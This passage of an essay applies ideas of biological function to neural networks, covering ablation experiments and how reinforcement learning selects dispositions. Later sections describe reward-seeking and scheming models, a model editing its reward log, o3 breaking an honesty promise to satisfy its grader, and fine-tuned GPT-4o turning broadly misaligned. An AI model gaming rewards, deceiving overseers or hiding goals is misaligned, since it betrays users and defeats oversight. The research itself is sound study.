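This reply is convincing for the network as a whole. It is weaker for the parts, since engineers don't know what most of the weights do. A part could get a function by contributing to something the designers wanted, but training may favor something they didn't want. Suppose engineers want a helpful assistant and train it to produce answers that people rate highly, and people rate flattery highly. Flattery is a defect given what the designers intended, but the weights that produce it have their values because it raised the ratings.

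A choice among finished models fits Garson's theory more easily. The candidates are of the same type and compete to be the one released, so whatever made the winner better than its rivals plausibly has a selected-effects function. But the choice can give a function only to traits that differ between models. If all the candidates contain the same component for grammar, choosing among them gives that component no function, even though the winner would be useless without it. Buller raised the same problem about a part that never varied between competing versions of an organ.

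Gradient descent on a single network is therefore not selection in Sober's sense, and it is selection in Garson's sense only if parts of the network count as a population. We can still ask whether a part or a behaviour is there because it affected the loss itself or because it was tied to something else that did. This question is about the causal history of one network, so it has an answer whether or not there were other networks to compete with. In the worked example, *u* is a driver and *v* is a passenger. If training produced the weights behind flattery because flattery got high ratings, then flattery is also a driver, even though nobody wanted it.

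## Which parts of a trained network are functional and which are passengers?

The network in the last worked example had only one weight, so it was easy to see that training had rewarded *u* and that *v* had only come along with it. Nobody can see this directly in a network with billions of weights, so researchers study parts larger than single weights and test what each part does and how it arose.

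The smallest part researchers usually study is a neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and typically outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This output is the neuron's activation. A layer is a set of neurons that work side by side and feed their activations to the next layer. Language models also contain attention heads. For each word in a text, an attention head calculates how much to draw on other words and brings in information from them accordingly. A circuit is a group of parts, often in several layers, that together perform one operation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a circuit of attention heads that identifies indirect objects. Given "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", such a circuit helps a model continue with "Mary".

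### Removing a part and preventing it

Ablation means switching off part of a trained network, usually by setting its activation to zero, and measuring what gets worse. If a network can no longer recognise cats without a certain neuron, the neuron contributes to that capacity and so has a causal-role function, but the ablation doesn't show why the neuron formed.

Researchers can come closer to testing whether there was selection for a part of a network by intervening during training. They often add a penalty to the loss that discourages gradient descent from building the part, then compare the result with a normally trained network. If the penalised network is worse, the part probably helped to produce the normal one.

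The two tests can disagree. *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions* (Mace, 2025) describes an experiment in which they did. Bernier and colleagues silenced a brain region called the dentate gyrus while mice were learning to fear a place where they received shocks, and the mice failed to form the memory. But when the researchers silenced the region later, as trained mice returned to that place, the mice still remembered. Someone who ran only the later test might have concluded that the region had no role in the memory.

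For a part of a network, there are four possible verdicts:

| Verdict | Effect of ablating it now | Evidence needed from training |
|---|---|---|
| Driver, still used | Harm | Its effect lowered the loss while it was forming |
| By-product, now used | Harm | It formed for another reason, and the network began to use it later |
| Vestige | Little or none | Its effect once lowered the loss, and ablating it at that stage did harm |
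| Never useful | Little or none | Ablating it did little at any stage, and preventing it costs nothing |

The insects' paleness was a by-product that became useful as camouflage, an emu's wings are vestiges, and the *ELO1* mutation in yeast was never useful. If a network starts using a by-product, further training can preserve it for its new effect, so it may no longer be just a by-product.

Neither test is conclusive on its own. A harmless ablation may only mean that another part does the same job, as when either of two genes is enough to protect an organism. A harmful ablation can also make a useless part look functional. Suppose an obsolete part adds 5 to some internal signal, and a later part subtracts 5 to cancel it. Ablating only the obsolete part leaves the signal 5 too low and damages the network, but ablating both parts would do no harm.

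Using a training penalty to prevent a part from forming has similar problems. If the network does just as well without the part, training may have found another route to the same result, like the hatch in the modified version of Sober's toy. The part could still have formed in the normal network because it lowered the loss. If the network does worse, the penalty may have blocked something else as well.

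A sharper test would leave the part in place but ignore one of its effects when calculating the slopes that guide training. If the part formed anyway, that effect was not what reinforced it. In the example with one weight, ignoring *v* would change nothing, while ignoring *u* would leave the weight at zero. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight, activation and slope during training, which gives them the access they need for such tests. The tests are still difficult because there are so many of these quantities and they all interact.

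### Neurons that respond to one class

Networks that classify images contain class-selective neurons, which respond much more strongly to one class, such as cats, than to the others. This selectivity does not by itself show that the network needs these neurons to recognise cats. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues ablated individual neurons and found that the more selective ones were no more important to overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found the same year that ablating selective neurons reduced accuracy for particular classes, but often raised it for others, which offset the loss.

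Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, went further and changed how much selectivity networks developed in the first place. They measured it with the index

(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is a neuron's average activation for its favourite class and *b* is its average for the rest. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. Leavitt and Morcos added the network's average index to the loss, either as a penalty or as a reward, and trained 20 networks at each strength.

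In an 18-layer network, a moderate penalty on selectivity lowered its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in the normal network, and it fell only when selectivity was reduced further. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength tried. In another network, on an easier set of images, cutting selectivity by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points.

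The selectivity might have spread across combinations of neurons, where the index would miss it, so Leavitt and Morcos calculated the most selectivity that any weighted combination of neurons could recover. That maximum had also fallen. These networks therefore normally develop more class selectivity than they need, though the result doesn't explain why they develop it.

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked class selectivity in a 50-layer network over 90 passes through its training images. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass, then fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last ones. In most of the early and middle layers, ablating selective neurons did more damage during the first few passes than later. A strong penalty on selectivity in these layers permanently reduced accuracy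 if it applied throughout training, but made little difference if it began after the first pass.

This makes selective neurons in the early and middle layers the best candidates I know of for vestiges. Selective neurons in the last layers are still in use, since ablating them did more damage throughout training than ablating random neurons. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that early in training the network behaves almost like a single layer, so its last layers can use crude class signals from earlier layers as a shortcut.

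The strength of the penalty probably explains the apparent contradiction between this result and the earlier finding that networks improve with less selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos got their best accuracy at a strength of 1, and in the 50-layer network a penalty of that strength had little effect whenever it began. The damage from starting early appeared at a strength of 5 and was clear at 10 and 20. Networks can therefore do without some of their early selectivity but not nearly all of it.

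The argument that selectivity is a vestige has two weaknesses. First, even in the first few passes, ablating random neurons in the early and middle layers did more damage than ablating the selective ones, so the selective neurons were never especially important there. Second, a strong penalty at the start of training may interfere with more than selectivity, since both penalising and rewarding selectivity made the network predict too narrow a range of classes for the first few passes.

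### Attention to grammar

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment on BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in a grammatical relation, such as the one between a noun and its adjective. Researchers already knew that ablating specialised heads did more harm than ablating others. But among models trained from different random starting weights, those with more of this grammatical attention weren't better at language tasks, so it might have been only a side effect.

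Chen and colleagues followed the attention pattern through training. It appeared abruptly, while the loss was falling steeply. Soon afterwards the model improved at a test in which it had to prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. They then trained models with a penalty or a reward for attention between grammatically linked words. These are the averages of three runs after 100,000 training steps:

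| Grammatical attention | Loss (lower is better) | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing grammatical attention throughout training made the model worse overall and prevented its sudden improvement in grammar. Together with the earlier ablations, this is good evidence that grammatical attention is a driver and that the trained model still uses it. However, rewarding the model for more of it gave the worst loss of all.

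In the last row, briefly delaying grammatical attention slightly improved the loss, apparently because the model had time to learn another useful strategy that grammatical attention normally displaces. The advantage was no longer significant after longer training. If the suppression lasted too long, the model relied on the other strategy and the sharp rise in grammatical attention never occurred.

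The immediate fall in the loss can explain why the pattern first appeared, but the later improvement in grammar can't, because later benefits don't affect gradient descent's earlier updates. The penalty applied to attention between linked words whatever the model used it for, and these words may carry other useful information about each other. The experiment therefore shows more clearly that the attention helped than that it helped by tracking grammar.

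### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one that responds to city names, date formats and pieces of computer code. But according to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), a neuron can seem to respond to several concepts only because they share a word, such as "bank" for a river bank and a savings bank.

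Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that networks pack several features into the same neurons because they have more features to represent than neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as "written in French". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory. Suppose a network has room for one number but needs to keep track of two features, each either present (1) or absent (0). It can store the first minus the second. A result of 1 then means that only the first is present, and −1 means that only the second is. This fails when both are present, because the result is 0, the same as when neither is present. If each feature occurs in 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are present in one in 10,000 inputs.

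On this explanation, sharing is itself useful, because a network that reserved its one number for a single feature would lose the other completely. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the choice as a trade-off between features that compete for limited capacity.

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues show that a neuron can also come to represent several features by accident, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The starting weights are random, so the same neuron may happen to respond slightly more than any other to both dogs and aeroplanes. Training can then strengthen both responses because each is useful.

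We can estimate how often this happens. If there are *m* neurons, the chance that two features start out with the same best neuron is 1/*m*. With *n* features there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of overlapping pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1) / (2*m*)

For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that is about five pairs. In the simple network that Lecomte and colleagues studied, about half of these overlaps survived training. The neuron's responses to dogs and to aeroplanes are then both drivers, but their overlap in one neuron is a passenger.

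Training wider networks is one way to tell the explanations apart. If sharing is due to lack of room, it should largely disappear once there is room for every feature. If it is accidental, doubling the number of neurons should only halve the number of overlaps. The accidental explanation probably works best for features that rarely occur together. In the simple network they never did, so sharing did no harm. If dogs and aeroplanes often appeared in the same picture, the two responses would interfere, and training would tend to separate them.

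Some cases need neither explanation. Suppose one neuron outputs the sum of two features and another outputs their difference. Each neuron responds to both features, but there is no shortage of room and no interference, since later layers can recover both features exactly by adding and subtracting the outputs. It is then a poor question whether one of these neurons is functional, because the network uses them as a pair.

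### Removable layers and compensation

Researchers can sometimes remove whole layers from a trained network without doing much harm. In 2016, Veit, Wilber and Belongie found that they could delete almost any single block of layers from a residual network trained on images with little effect on accuracy. Deleting one layer from an older type of network reduced accuracy to chance. In a residual network, each block adds its output to a running total, so the rest of the total still gets through when a block is deleted. Current language models share this design. In 2024, Gromov and colleagues removed up to about half of the layers from some open language models. After a little retraining, the models did almost as well as before on question-answering tests.

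This doesn't show that half of the layers were passengers. Retraining may have let the remaining layers take over what the missing ones did, and the missing layers may have mattered for tasks outside the tests. Even if they did nothing in the trained network, they could have been useful earlier in training.

Compensation can also happen without retraining. Rushing and Nanda (2024), cited by Hu and colleagues, found that when they ablated an attention head, later parts of the model partly made up for the loss. Suppose a head adds 3 points to a model's score for the right word and a later head adds 1. If the later head adds 3 once the earlier one is gone, the total falls only from 4 to 3. The ablation makes the earlier head look as if it contributed 1 point, when it actually contributed 3. The ability to compensate is probably a by-product too, because parts don't normally go missing during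 training. An exception is training with dropout, which switches off random parts at each step and so favors networks that work well without them.

Ablation can also exaggerate a part's importance. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which zebra finches stopped singing normally as soon as researchers silenced a certain brain region, but birds that permanently lost the region recovered their song. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions that could work without the silenced one.

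More recent studies often ablate groups of neurons, or a signal that many neurons carry. In the language model studied in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), one unit distinguished words like "the" and "of" from words like "river". Ablating it barely changed the model's predictions, because many other units carried the same information. The study therefore recommends removing the signal from all the units at once.

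*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports that 2,672 neurons in a small language model, about 7% of the total, had close counterparts in a separately trained model. Ablating these neurons harmed the model's predictions far more than ablating the same number of other neurons from the same layers. Since the two models started from different random weights, these neurons are unlikely to have all formed by accident. The argument is similar to the one for the independent lactase mutations.

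The choice of neurons can be unreliable. If many neurons carry nearly the same information, a statistical method may pick different ones from different samples of data. Regression has the same problem with closely correlated traits. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) recommends repeating the selection on at least five resampled datasets, and treats the result as doubtful if two selections share, on average, less than 70% of the neurons that appear in either.

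### Does an explanation need the training history?

Naomi Saphra, one of the researchers behind the BERT experiment, argues that most research on the inside of networks neglects how training produced what is there. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra compares researchers who examine only finished networks to people who explained animals without evolution. Such researchers can easily mistake a vestige or a side effect for something essential. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra adds that ablation isn't enough to prevent this mistake. If a model gets worse at French when researchers switch off a neuron, the neuron may be important for French, or it may just interact strongly with the rest of the model.

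Saphra recommends checking whether a structure and the ability it supposedly provides appear at the same time in training, as grammatical attention and grammatical ability nearly did in BERT. Another check is to train the same network many times from different random starting weights and see whether the runs with more of the structure also have more of the ability. This resembles breeding several lines of foxes for tameness instead of one.

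The opposing view is that an account of the present mechanism is enough. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe a kind of explanation that identifies the parts of a system, what they do, and how their organisation produces the behaviour, and so shows how someone could change that behaviour. This kind of explanation doesn't require studying training, though they don't argue against doing so. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use the example of a cash register. We can explain that it adds, that it does so by carrying digits, and which components do the carrying, without mentioning who built it or what earlier models were like.

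The opposing view is right that what a network does depends only on its design and weights. Two networks that match in both will respond identically to every input, even if one was trained for years and the other arose by chance. Saphra accepts that some claims need no history, for example that a neuron responds to a certain property. But explaining why a part exists does require its history. History is also useful evidence about what the part does now, because nobody can trace every interaction in a large network. For example, if a part appeared long before the ability it supposedly provides, there is reason to recheck whether it provides that ability.

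*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a shift from analysing finished models to following them through training. To see when a part becomes necessary, researchers can repeat the same ablation on copies of the model saved at different stages of training, a simple method outlined on a Bau Lab course page.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* tracked units that combine two inputs logically as networks trained on two tasks. In networks learning to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, the share of such units jumped from almost none to 48% just as the networks learned to solve new examples. In a language model, the same signal in the first layer faded steadily during training. The fading could mean that these units were useful at first and became vestigial, or that they were left over from the random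 starting weights and never helped. Ablating them in an early copy of the model would help distinguish these explanations.

A part and the job it does can also have different histories. Hu and colleagues cite studies from 2024 in which a circuit's method stayed much the same during training while its components changed. An attention head in the finished model may therefore have only recently taken over a job that training first reinforced in another head. Ablating the newer head in an early copy of the model would do no harm, so a researcher who looked only at that head would date the job far too late.

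## Which dispositions does reinforcement learning select for?

A disposition is a tendency, such as flattering users or double-checking arithmetic, that researchers measure by counting how often it appears in what a model writes. They can do this even though a disposition usually depends on many parts of the network and those parts can change during training. In current language models, many dispositions become more or less common during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts.

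Each complete attempt is called a rollout. For a programming task, it includes the model's reasoning, the commands it runs and the finished program. The grader may be a set of automatic tests or a second network that predicts how people would rate the answer, and its score is the reward. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and training compares each rollout's reward with the group's average. Training then adjusts the weights to make the words of above-average rollouts more likely and those of below-average rollouts less likely.

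Suppose a successful rollout contains a correct proof, a joke and a needless apology. Training makes all three more likely, because the method scores the whole rollout and doesn't track which parts earned the score. The joke and the apology hitchhike on the proof, just as neutral mutations in a yeast cell hitchhike on a helpful one.

Rollouts also add competition, which was absent when a single network learned to predict text. Training compares the rollouts in a group and makes the network more likely to produce ones like those with above-average reward. Rollouts don't literally reproduce, but I think this is close enough to copying for Sober's two definitions to apply, with reward in place of fitness.

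### The covariance rule

An idealised form of this training, the natural policy gradient, measures the size of each step by how much it changes the model's behaviour, not by how far it moves the weights. Suppose the network is flexible enough to adjust the probability of every possible rollout separately. If a rollout has probability *π* and reward *R*, and the average reward is *R̄*, then

d*π*/d*t* = *π*(*R* − *R̄*)

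Now let *p* be the share of rollouts that show some disposition. Let *R*₁ be the average reward of those rollouts and *R*₀ the average reward of the rest. Adding up the equation over all rollouts with the disposition gives d*p*/d*t* = *p*(*R*₁ − *R̄*). Since *R̄* = *pR*₁ + (1 − *p*)*R*₀, the bracket equals (1 − *p*)(*R*₁ − *R*₀), so

d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*R*₁ − *R*₀)

The right-hand side is the covariance between the disposition and reward, as in the first term of the Price equation. So there is selection of a disposition, meaning it spreads, whenever rollouts that show it earn more reward on average, whether or not it causes the higher reward.

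Suppose a model solves mathematics problems by working step by step in half of its rollouts. Those rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The model also writes "let's take this carefully" in 80% of the step-by-step rollouts and 20% of the others, but the phrase has no effect on whether the answer is right.

At first the phrase appears in 50% of rollouts. The average reward is 0.8 for rollouts with the phrase and 0.2 for those without it, so the phrase's covariance with reward is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. The skill's covariance with reward is 0.25. A small step that raises the skill's frequency from 50% to 55% therefore raises the phrase's frequency from 50% to 53%.

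| Rollouts with the skill | Rollouts with the phrase | Average reward with the phrase | Average reward without it | Covariance of phrase and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 74% | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The phrase hitchhikes, becoming more common only because training removes the unsuccessful rollouts, where it was rare. It levels off at 80% of answers because successful rollouts earn the same reward with or without it, so training doesn't change the share of them that contain it.

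### Does the phrase do anything?

The same figures could arise if the phrase did help. Each word a language model writes affects the ones that follow, so writing "let's take this carefully" might prompt it to work step by step. Researchers can test this by inserting the phrase at the start of every rollout. The average reward will stay at 0.5 if the phrase has no effect, and rise to 0.8 if it accounts for the whole difference.

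A model could also write "wait, let me check that" more often without getting better at judging when to trust or revise its answers. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes this judgement from the ability to produce answers, and attributes self-reflection mainly to improvements in judgement.

A length penalty would eventually remove the useless phrase, but the phrase would spread first. Suppose the penalty lowers the reward of rollouts containing the phrase by 0.05. The phrase's initial covariance with reward falls only from 0.15 to 0.1375, so it still spreads to about 75% of rollouts. Once nearly every rollout has the skill, the penalty is the main remaining source of differences in reward, and the phrase declines. Under the idealised rule, the phrase takes almost six times as long to fall back to 50% as the skill takes to reach 99%. Developers who stopped training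 when the model had mastered the task would therefore release it with the phrase near its peak frequency.

More varied tasks can help if they break the correlation. Suppose half of the training tasks are of a second kind, where the phrase is equally common in good and bad rollouts. If the model has one general tendency to use the phrase, the average push on that tendency halves. If the phrase instead appears mostly in bad rollouts on the second kind of task, the two pushes can cancel. But if the model can tell the two kinds of task apart, it may learn to use the phrase often in one and rarely in the other.

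Another remedy is to give separate credit to separate parts of a rollout. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) compares this approach with ordinary GRPO. The largest gain, 11.5 points, came on ScienceWorld, where a rollout lasts 30 turns and combines navigating, handling objects and following procedures. Tasks with few steps benefited little. The published error bars do not cover differences between training runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The comparison also measured task success, not the number of useless habits, though crediting the right part of a rollout should reinforce fewer of them.

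### Where real training departs from the rule

*Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* provides some support for the idealised picture. It found that the success rates of different reasoning patterns stayed fairly stable during reinforcement learning, while training changed how often the model used each one. But it also found that training mainly altered a small set of critical words. The update may apply to the whole rollout, but it doesn't change every word much.

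Random rewards are a harder case for the rule. If a coin toss decides the reward, no disposition covaries with reward on average, so dispositions should not change systematically. *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR* describes an experiment in which random rewards nevertheless made Qwen, a family of language models from China, better at mathematics, but did not improve other models. The proposed explanation is that the training procedure suppressed behaviours that were already unlikely. A disposition can therefore become more common during reinforcement learning without any selection of it.

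### Patterns that cause their own selection

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model to predict which motivations training will produce. It treats a model's decisions as the result of many computations, called cognitive patterns. One pattern might make a cleaning robot reach for rubbish whenever its camera detects some. A pattern's influence is how much the model's actions depend on it, and training selects the pattern if that influence grows. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) recommends describing language models in these terms because they may match how training changes the models.

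We can predict a pattern's success by asking what it makes the model do and whether those actions cause the pattern to gain influence. Suppose a programming model is rewarded for the number of tests it passes plus a score from a second network. A pattern that makes the model try to write correct programs will do well, but one that also makes it satisfy mistaken tests and write whatever the second network scores highly will do better. Training then favours the second pattern over the motivation that developers intended.

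A pattern can also be reinforced when it makes the model pursue something that has no effect on training. Suppose the computer logs each reward after using it to update the weights, so the logged number doesn't change them. If the model can raise that number only by passing the tests, a pattern that makes it try to get a high number into the log also makes it pass tests, and so gains influence. There is selection for seeking a high number in the log, although the number is only a correlate of selection. If the model learns to edit the log directly, the pattern stops producing reward and loses this advantage.

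The log-seeking pattern is a driver because it produced the successful work, even though what it seeks is a correlate. The useless phrase, by contrast, only appeared alongside successful reasoning.

### Equally successful motivations

Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motivation that could all earn the highest possible reward. A reward-seeker tries to get reward. A schemer has some other long-term goal and behaves well in training to keep the influence it needs to achieve that goal. A third kind of model has a collection of narrower drives, such as passing tests in one setting and pleasing a rater in another. The three kinds of model might behave very differently after training, but they earn the same reward as long as they behave alike.

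When two dispositions earn the same reward, how common each is after training depends heavily on how common it was at the start. Suppose 2% of rollouts come from reward-seeking, 18% from a patchwork of drives, and 80% from patterns that fail. If the first two always earn 1 and the rest earn 0, training ends with 10% reward-seeking and 90% patchwork, and the ratio between them stays at one to nine throughout. Puria (2026) makes the related point in *Puria's Shortform* that rewarding a behaviour reinforces the motivation behind it at the expense of the model's other motivations in that setting.

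A pattern that never appears in a rollout can't benefit from the reward it would have earned. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* emphasises that which motivations the reward evaluates depends on what the model tries. Many models may finish training without learning certain ways of cheating because they never tried them. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates how an early lead can grow, which it calls "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

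There are arguments for expecting each of the three motivations. A general motive such as reward-seeking might need fewer weights than a long list of special rules. Special rules might be quicker and more reliable, because the model doesn't have to work out what the grader will reward. Schemers could have many different goals, so scheming might be likely overall even if scheming for any particular goal is improbable. I don't see how to weigh these arguments against each other without measurements.

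Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns against singling out reward-seeking, even among simple motivations. A model that instead sought influence over its future behaviour, or something else closely tied to selection, could be just as successful. Redwood Research also considers it far from certain that any of these motivations will arise. Developers can reduce the pressure towards them through inoculation prompting, which means changing the training instructions to ask for the behaviour that actually earns reward.

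### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

*Physics of RL* turns the argument about general motives into a toy model. In each rollout, the policy either reasons about how to get reward or relies on skills specific to the task. The more often it uses one approach, the faster it improves at that approach. The approach that earns more reward becomes more common, roughly as in the covariance rule.

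When training uses a single kind of task, reward-seeking can take over in two ways. It may earn more reward from the start and stay ahead until it dominates, or it may start out earning the same amount as the task-specific skill and improve faster. If the task-specific skill starts well ahead and also improves quickly, reward-seeking disappears.

Adding more kinds of task matters because practice can transfer. A trick learned on one puzzle may be useless on another, but practice at working out what a grader rewards may help with both. Suppose that a task-specific skill doesn't transfer at all, and that a general strategy benefits a tenth as much from practice on other tasks as from practice on the same task. If a fixed amount of training is divided equally among the tasks, the effective practice for each task is as follows.

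| Kinds of task | Task-specific skill | General strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% |
| 50 | 2% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

As the variety of tasks increases, a general strategy like reward-seeking and task-specific skills both get less practice per task, but the general strategy loses much less. In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could win even from a very low starting rate if there were enough kinds of task, provided it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the specific skills.

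The toy model assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't improve performance in reward-seeking rollouts. This is unrealistic, since a reward-seeking model still has to do the task after working out what the grader rewards. One reader also objected that the toy model should account for the extra reasoning about reward. If reward-seeking merely relies on the ordinary skill and adds a few paragraphs about the grader, improving the skill and omitting those paragraphs may be more efficient.

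Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a more formal framework meant to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed the framework and tested it on several reinforcement learning setups and models. Most arguments about how traits spread are still qualitative, and the researchers hope such measurements will make it possible to test them.

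The verbal habit shows why separating the pressures is useful. With the length penalty, the phrase's initial covariance with reward was 0.1375. Lande and Arnold's regression would divide this into +0.15 from the phrase's association with the skill and −0.0125 from the length penalty. A developer who saw only the total might conclude that the grader rewards the phrase itself, and change the grader. But the grader already penalises the phrase, so breaking its link with the skill would help more. The right remedy for a harmful trait likewise depends on which pressure made it common.

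Training on varied tasks may not always produce one general strategy. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* considers training that switches between objectives. If the model can easily tell the settings apart, it may learn a separate policy for each. It may also keep replacing one strategy with another as the objective changes. Varied tasks favour a general strategy only if something pushes the network to share what it learns between them.

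Task variety made the useless phrase less common, but it is predicted to strengthen reward-seeking. Variety weakens a hitchhiking trait that is linked with success in only a few tasks, and strengthens a disposition that brings success in all of them, even one the developers didn't want.

### Reward-seeking in the training of o3

A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, for example, the grader preferred one programming style and users preferred another. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The more the copies' behaviour followed the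 grader, the more reward-seeking the model was.

The researchers could have stated these preferences in the prompt, but a capable model might have disbelieved them or recognised that it was being tested. They found examples of the latter, including a model that chose the users' preference because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice.

They applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, which included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete a programming task only by breaking the promise. In the documents, OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite of what the grader preferred.

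| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 trials, so sampling error can't explain a change this large. The early copy kept its promise more often after reading either set of documents than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents drew attention to honesty in general. Comparing the two sets is therefore more informative than looking at either percentage alone.

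They also averaged results from 14 programming evaluations about harmless matters of style, such as the choice of quotation marks. The preference for the grader's side over the users' or developers' side rose during training, though the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents set two other authorities against each other instead, the effect changed little during training. It should have grown too if the late copy had simply become better at absorbing documents.

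The result may not apply to all reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 differs from the model in the original experiment in too many ways for us to tell which difference mattered. But the failed replication counts against the idea that rewarding correct answers is enough to create a reward-seeker.

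### Selection of reward-seeking, or selection for it?

Højmark and colleagues changed the beliefs that the late copy of o3 had about the grader, and its behaviour changed too. This is good evidence that those beliefs caused it to act differently. It shows what the disposition does, but to explain why the disposition became common, we need to know how it affected reward during training.

The rise in reward-seeking doesn't strictly establish selection of it, let alone selection for it. Selection of reward-seeking requires that rollouts showing it earned more reward on average than rollouts that didn't. They probably did, given how much the disposition grew, but the random-reward experiment shows that training can also change a model by means other than selection.

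Selection for reward-seeking would also require that reward-seeking caused the higher rewards. It could instead have hitchhiked on another trait. Perhaps o3 learned to plan carefully, careful plans often mentioned how someone would check the work, and only the planning improved the results. Thinking about graders would then have spread along with the planning, like the phrase about taking things carefully.

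Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. This is better evidence about causes, because the two versions differ in a known piece of training. But that training rewarded cheating, and a model can learn to exploit a faulty test without thinking about graders, so reward-seeking may have been a by-product of selection for cheating.

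Whether training selects for a disposition also depends on the alternatives. If a grader rewards exactly what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model can score higher than a careless one, but a competent model that follows the developers' intentions scores just as high. Training may then select for reward-seeking over carelessness but not over following intentions. To select for reward-seeking over following intentions, training needs tasks where the two lead to different behaviour and the grader gives reward-seeking a higher score, or where thinking about the grader makes the model better at the task.

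I suspect there was some selection for reward-seeking in o3, because a model that can work out what a flawed grader checks should earn more reward from it. But the published results are also compatible with reward-seeking having hitchhiked on another trait. OpenAI could test this by taking an early saved copy of the model, giving one version accurate beliefs about the real graders and another version inaccurate ones, and scoring both on the original training tasks. If the version with accurate beliefs earned more reward, using those beliefs was already helping the model at that stage. If the two versions scored the same, even on tasks with flawed graders, reward-seeking more likely spread by hitchhiking.

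## Which untrained behaviours come along with trained ones?

To find out whether reward-seeking hitchhiked in o3, researchers would have to go back to saved copies from one very large training run. Smaller experiments are easier to interpret. In these, researchers train a finished model a little further on one kind of behaviour (fine-tuning), then measure behaviours absent from the training examples. If one of those has changed, they can alter the examples and see whether the change goes away.

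### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the best-known case in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley's group called this emergent misalignment.

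The group also ran two controls. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither fine-tuning on secure code nor fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes had this effect. The educational control is more informative because the model still learned to write insecure code, so that habit alone is not enough to make a model praise Nazis. It seems to matter that the code harms someone who didn't ask for it.

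The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on wrong answers in any of these fields produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers to the same questions did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

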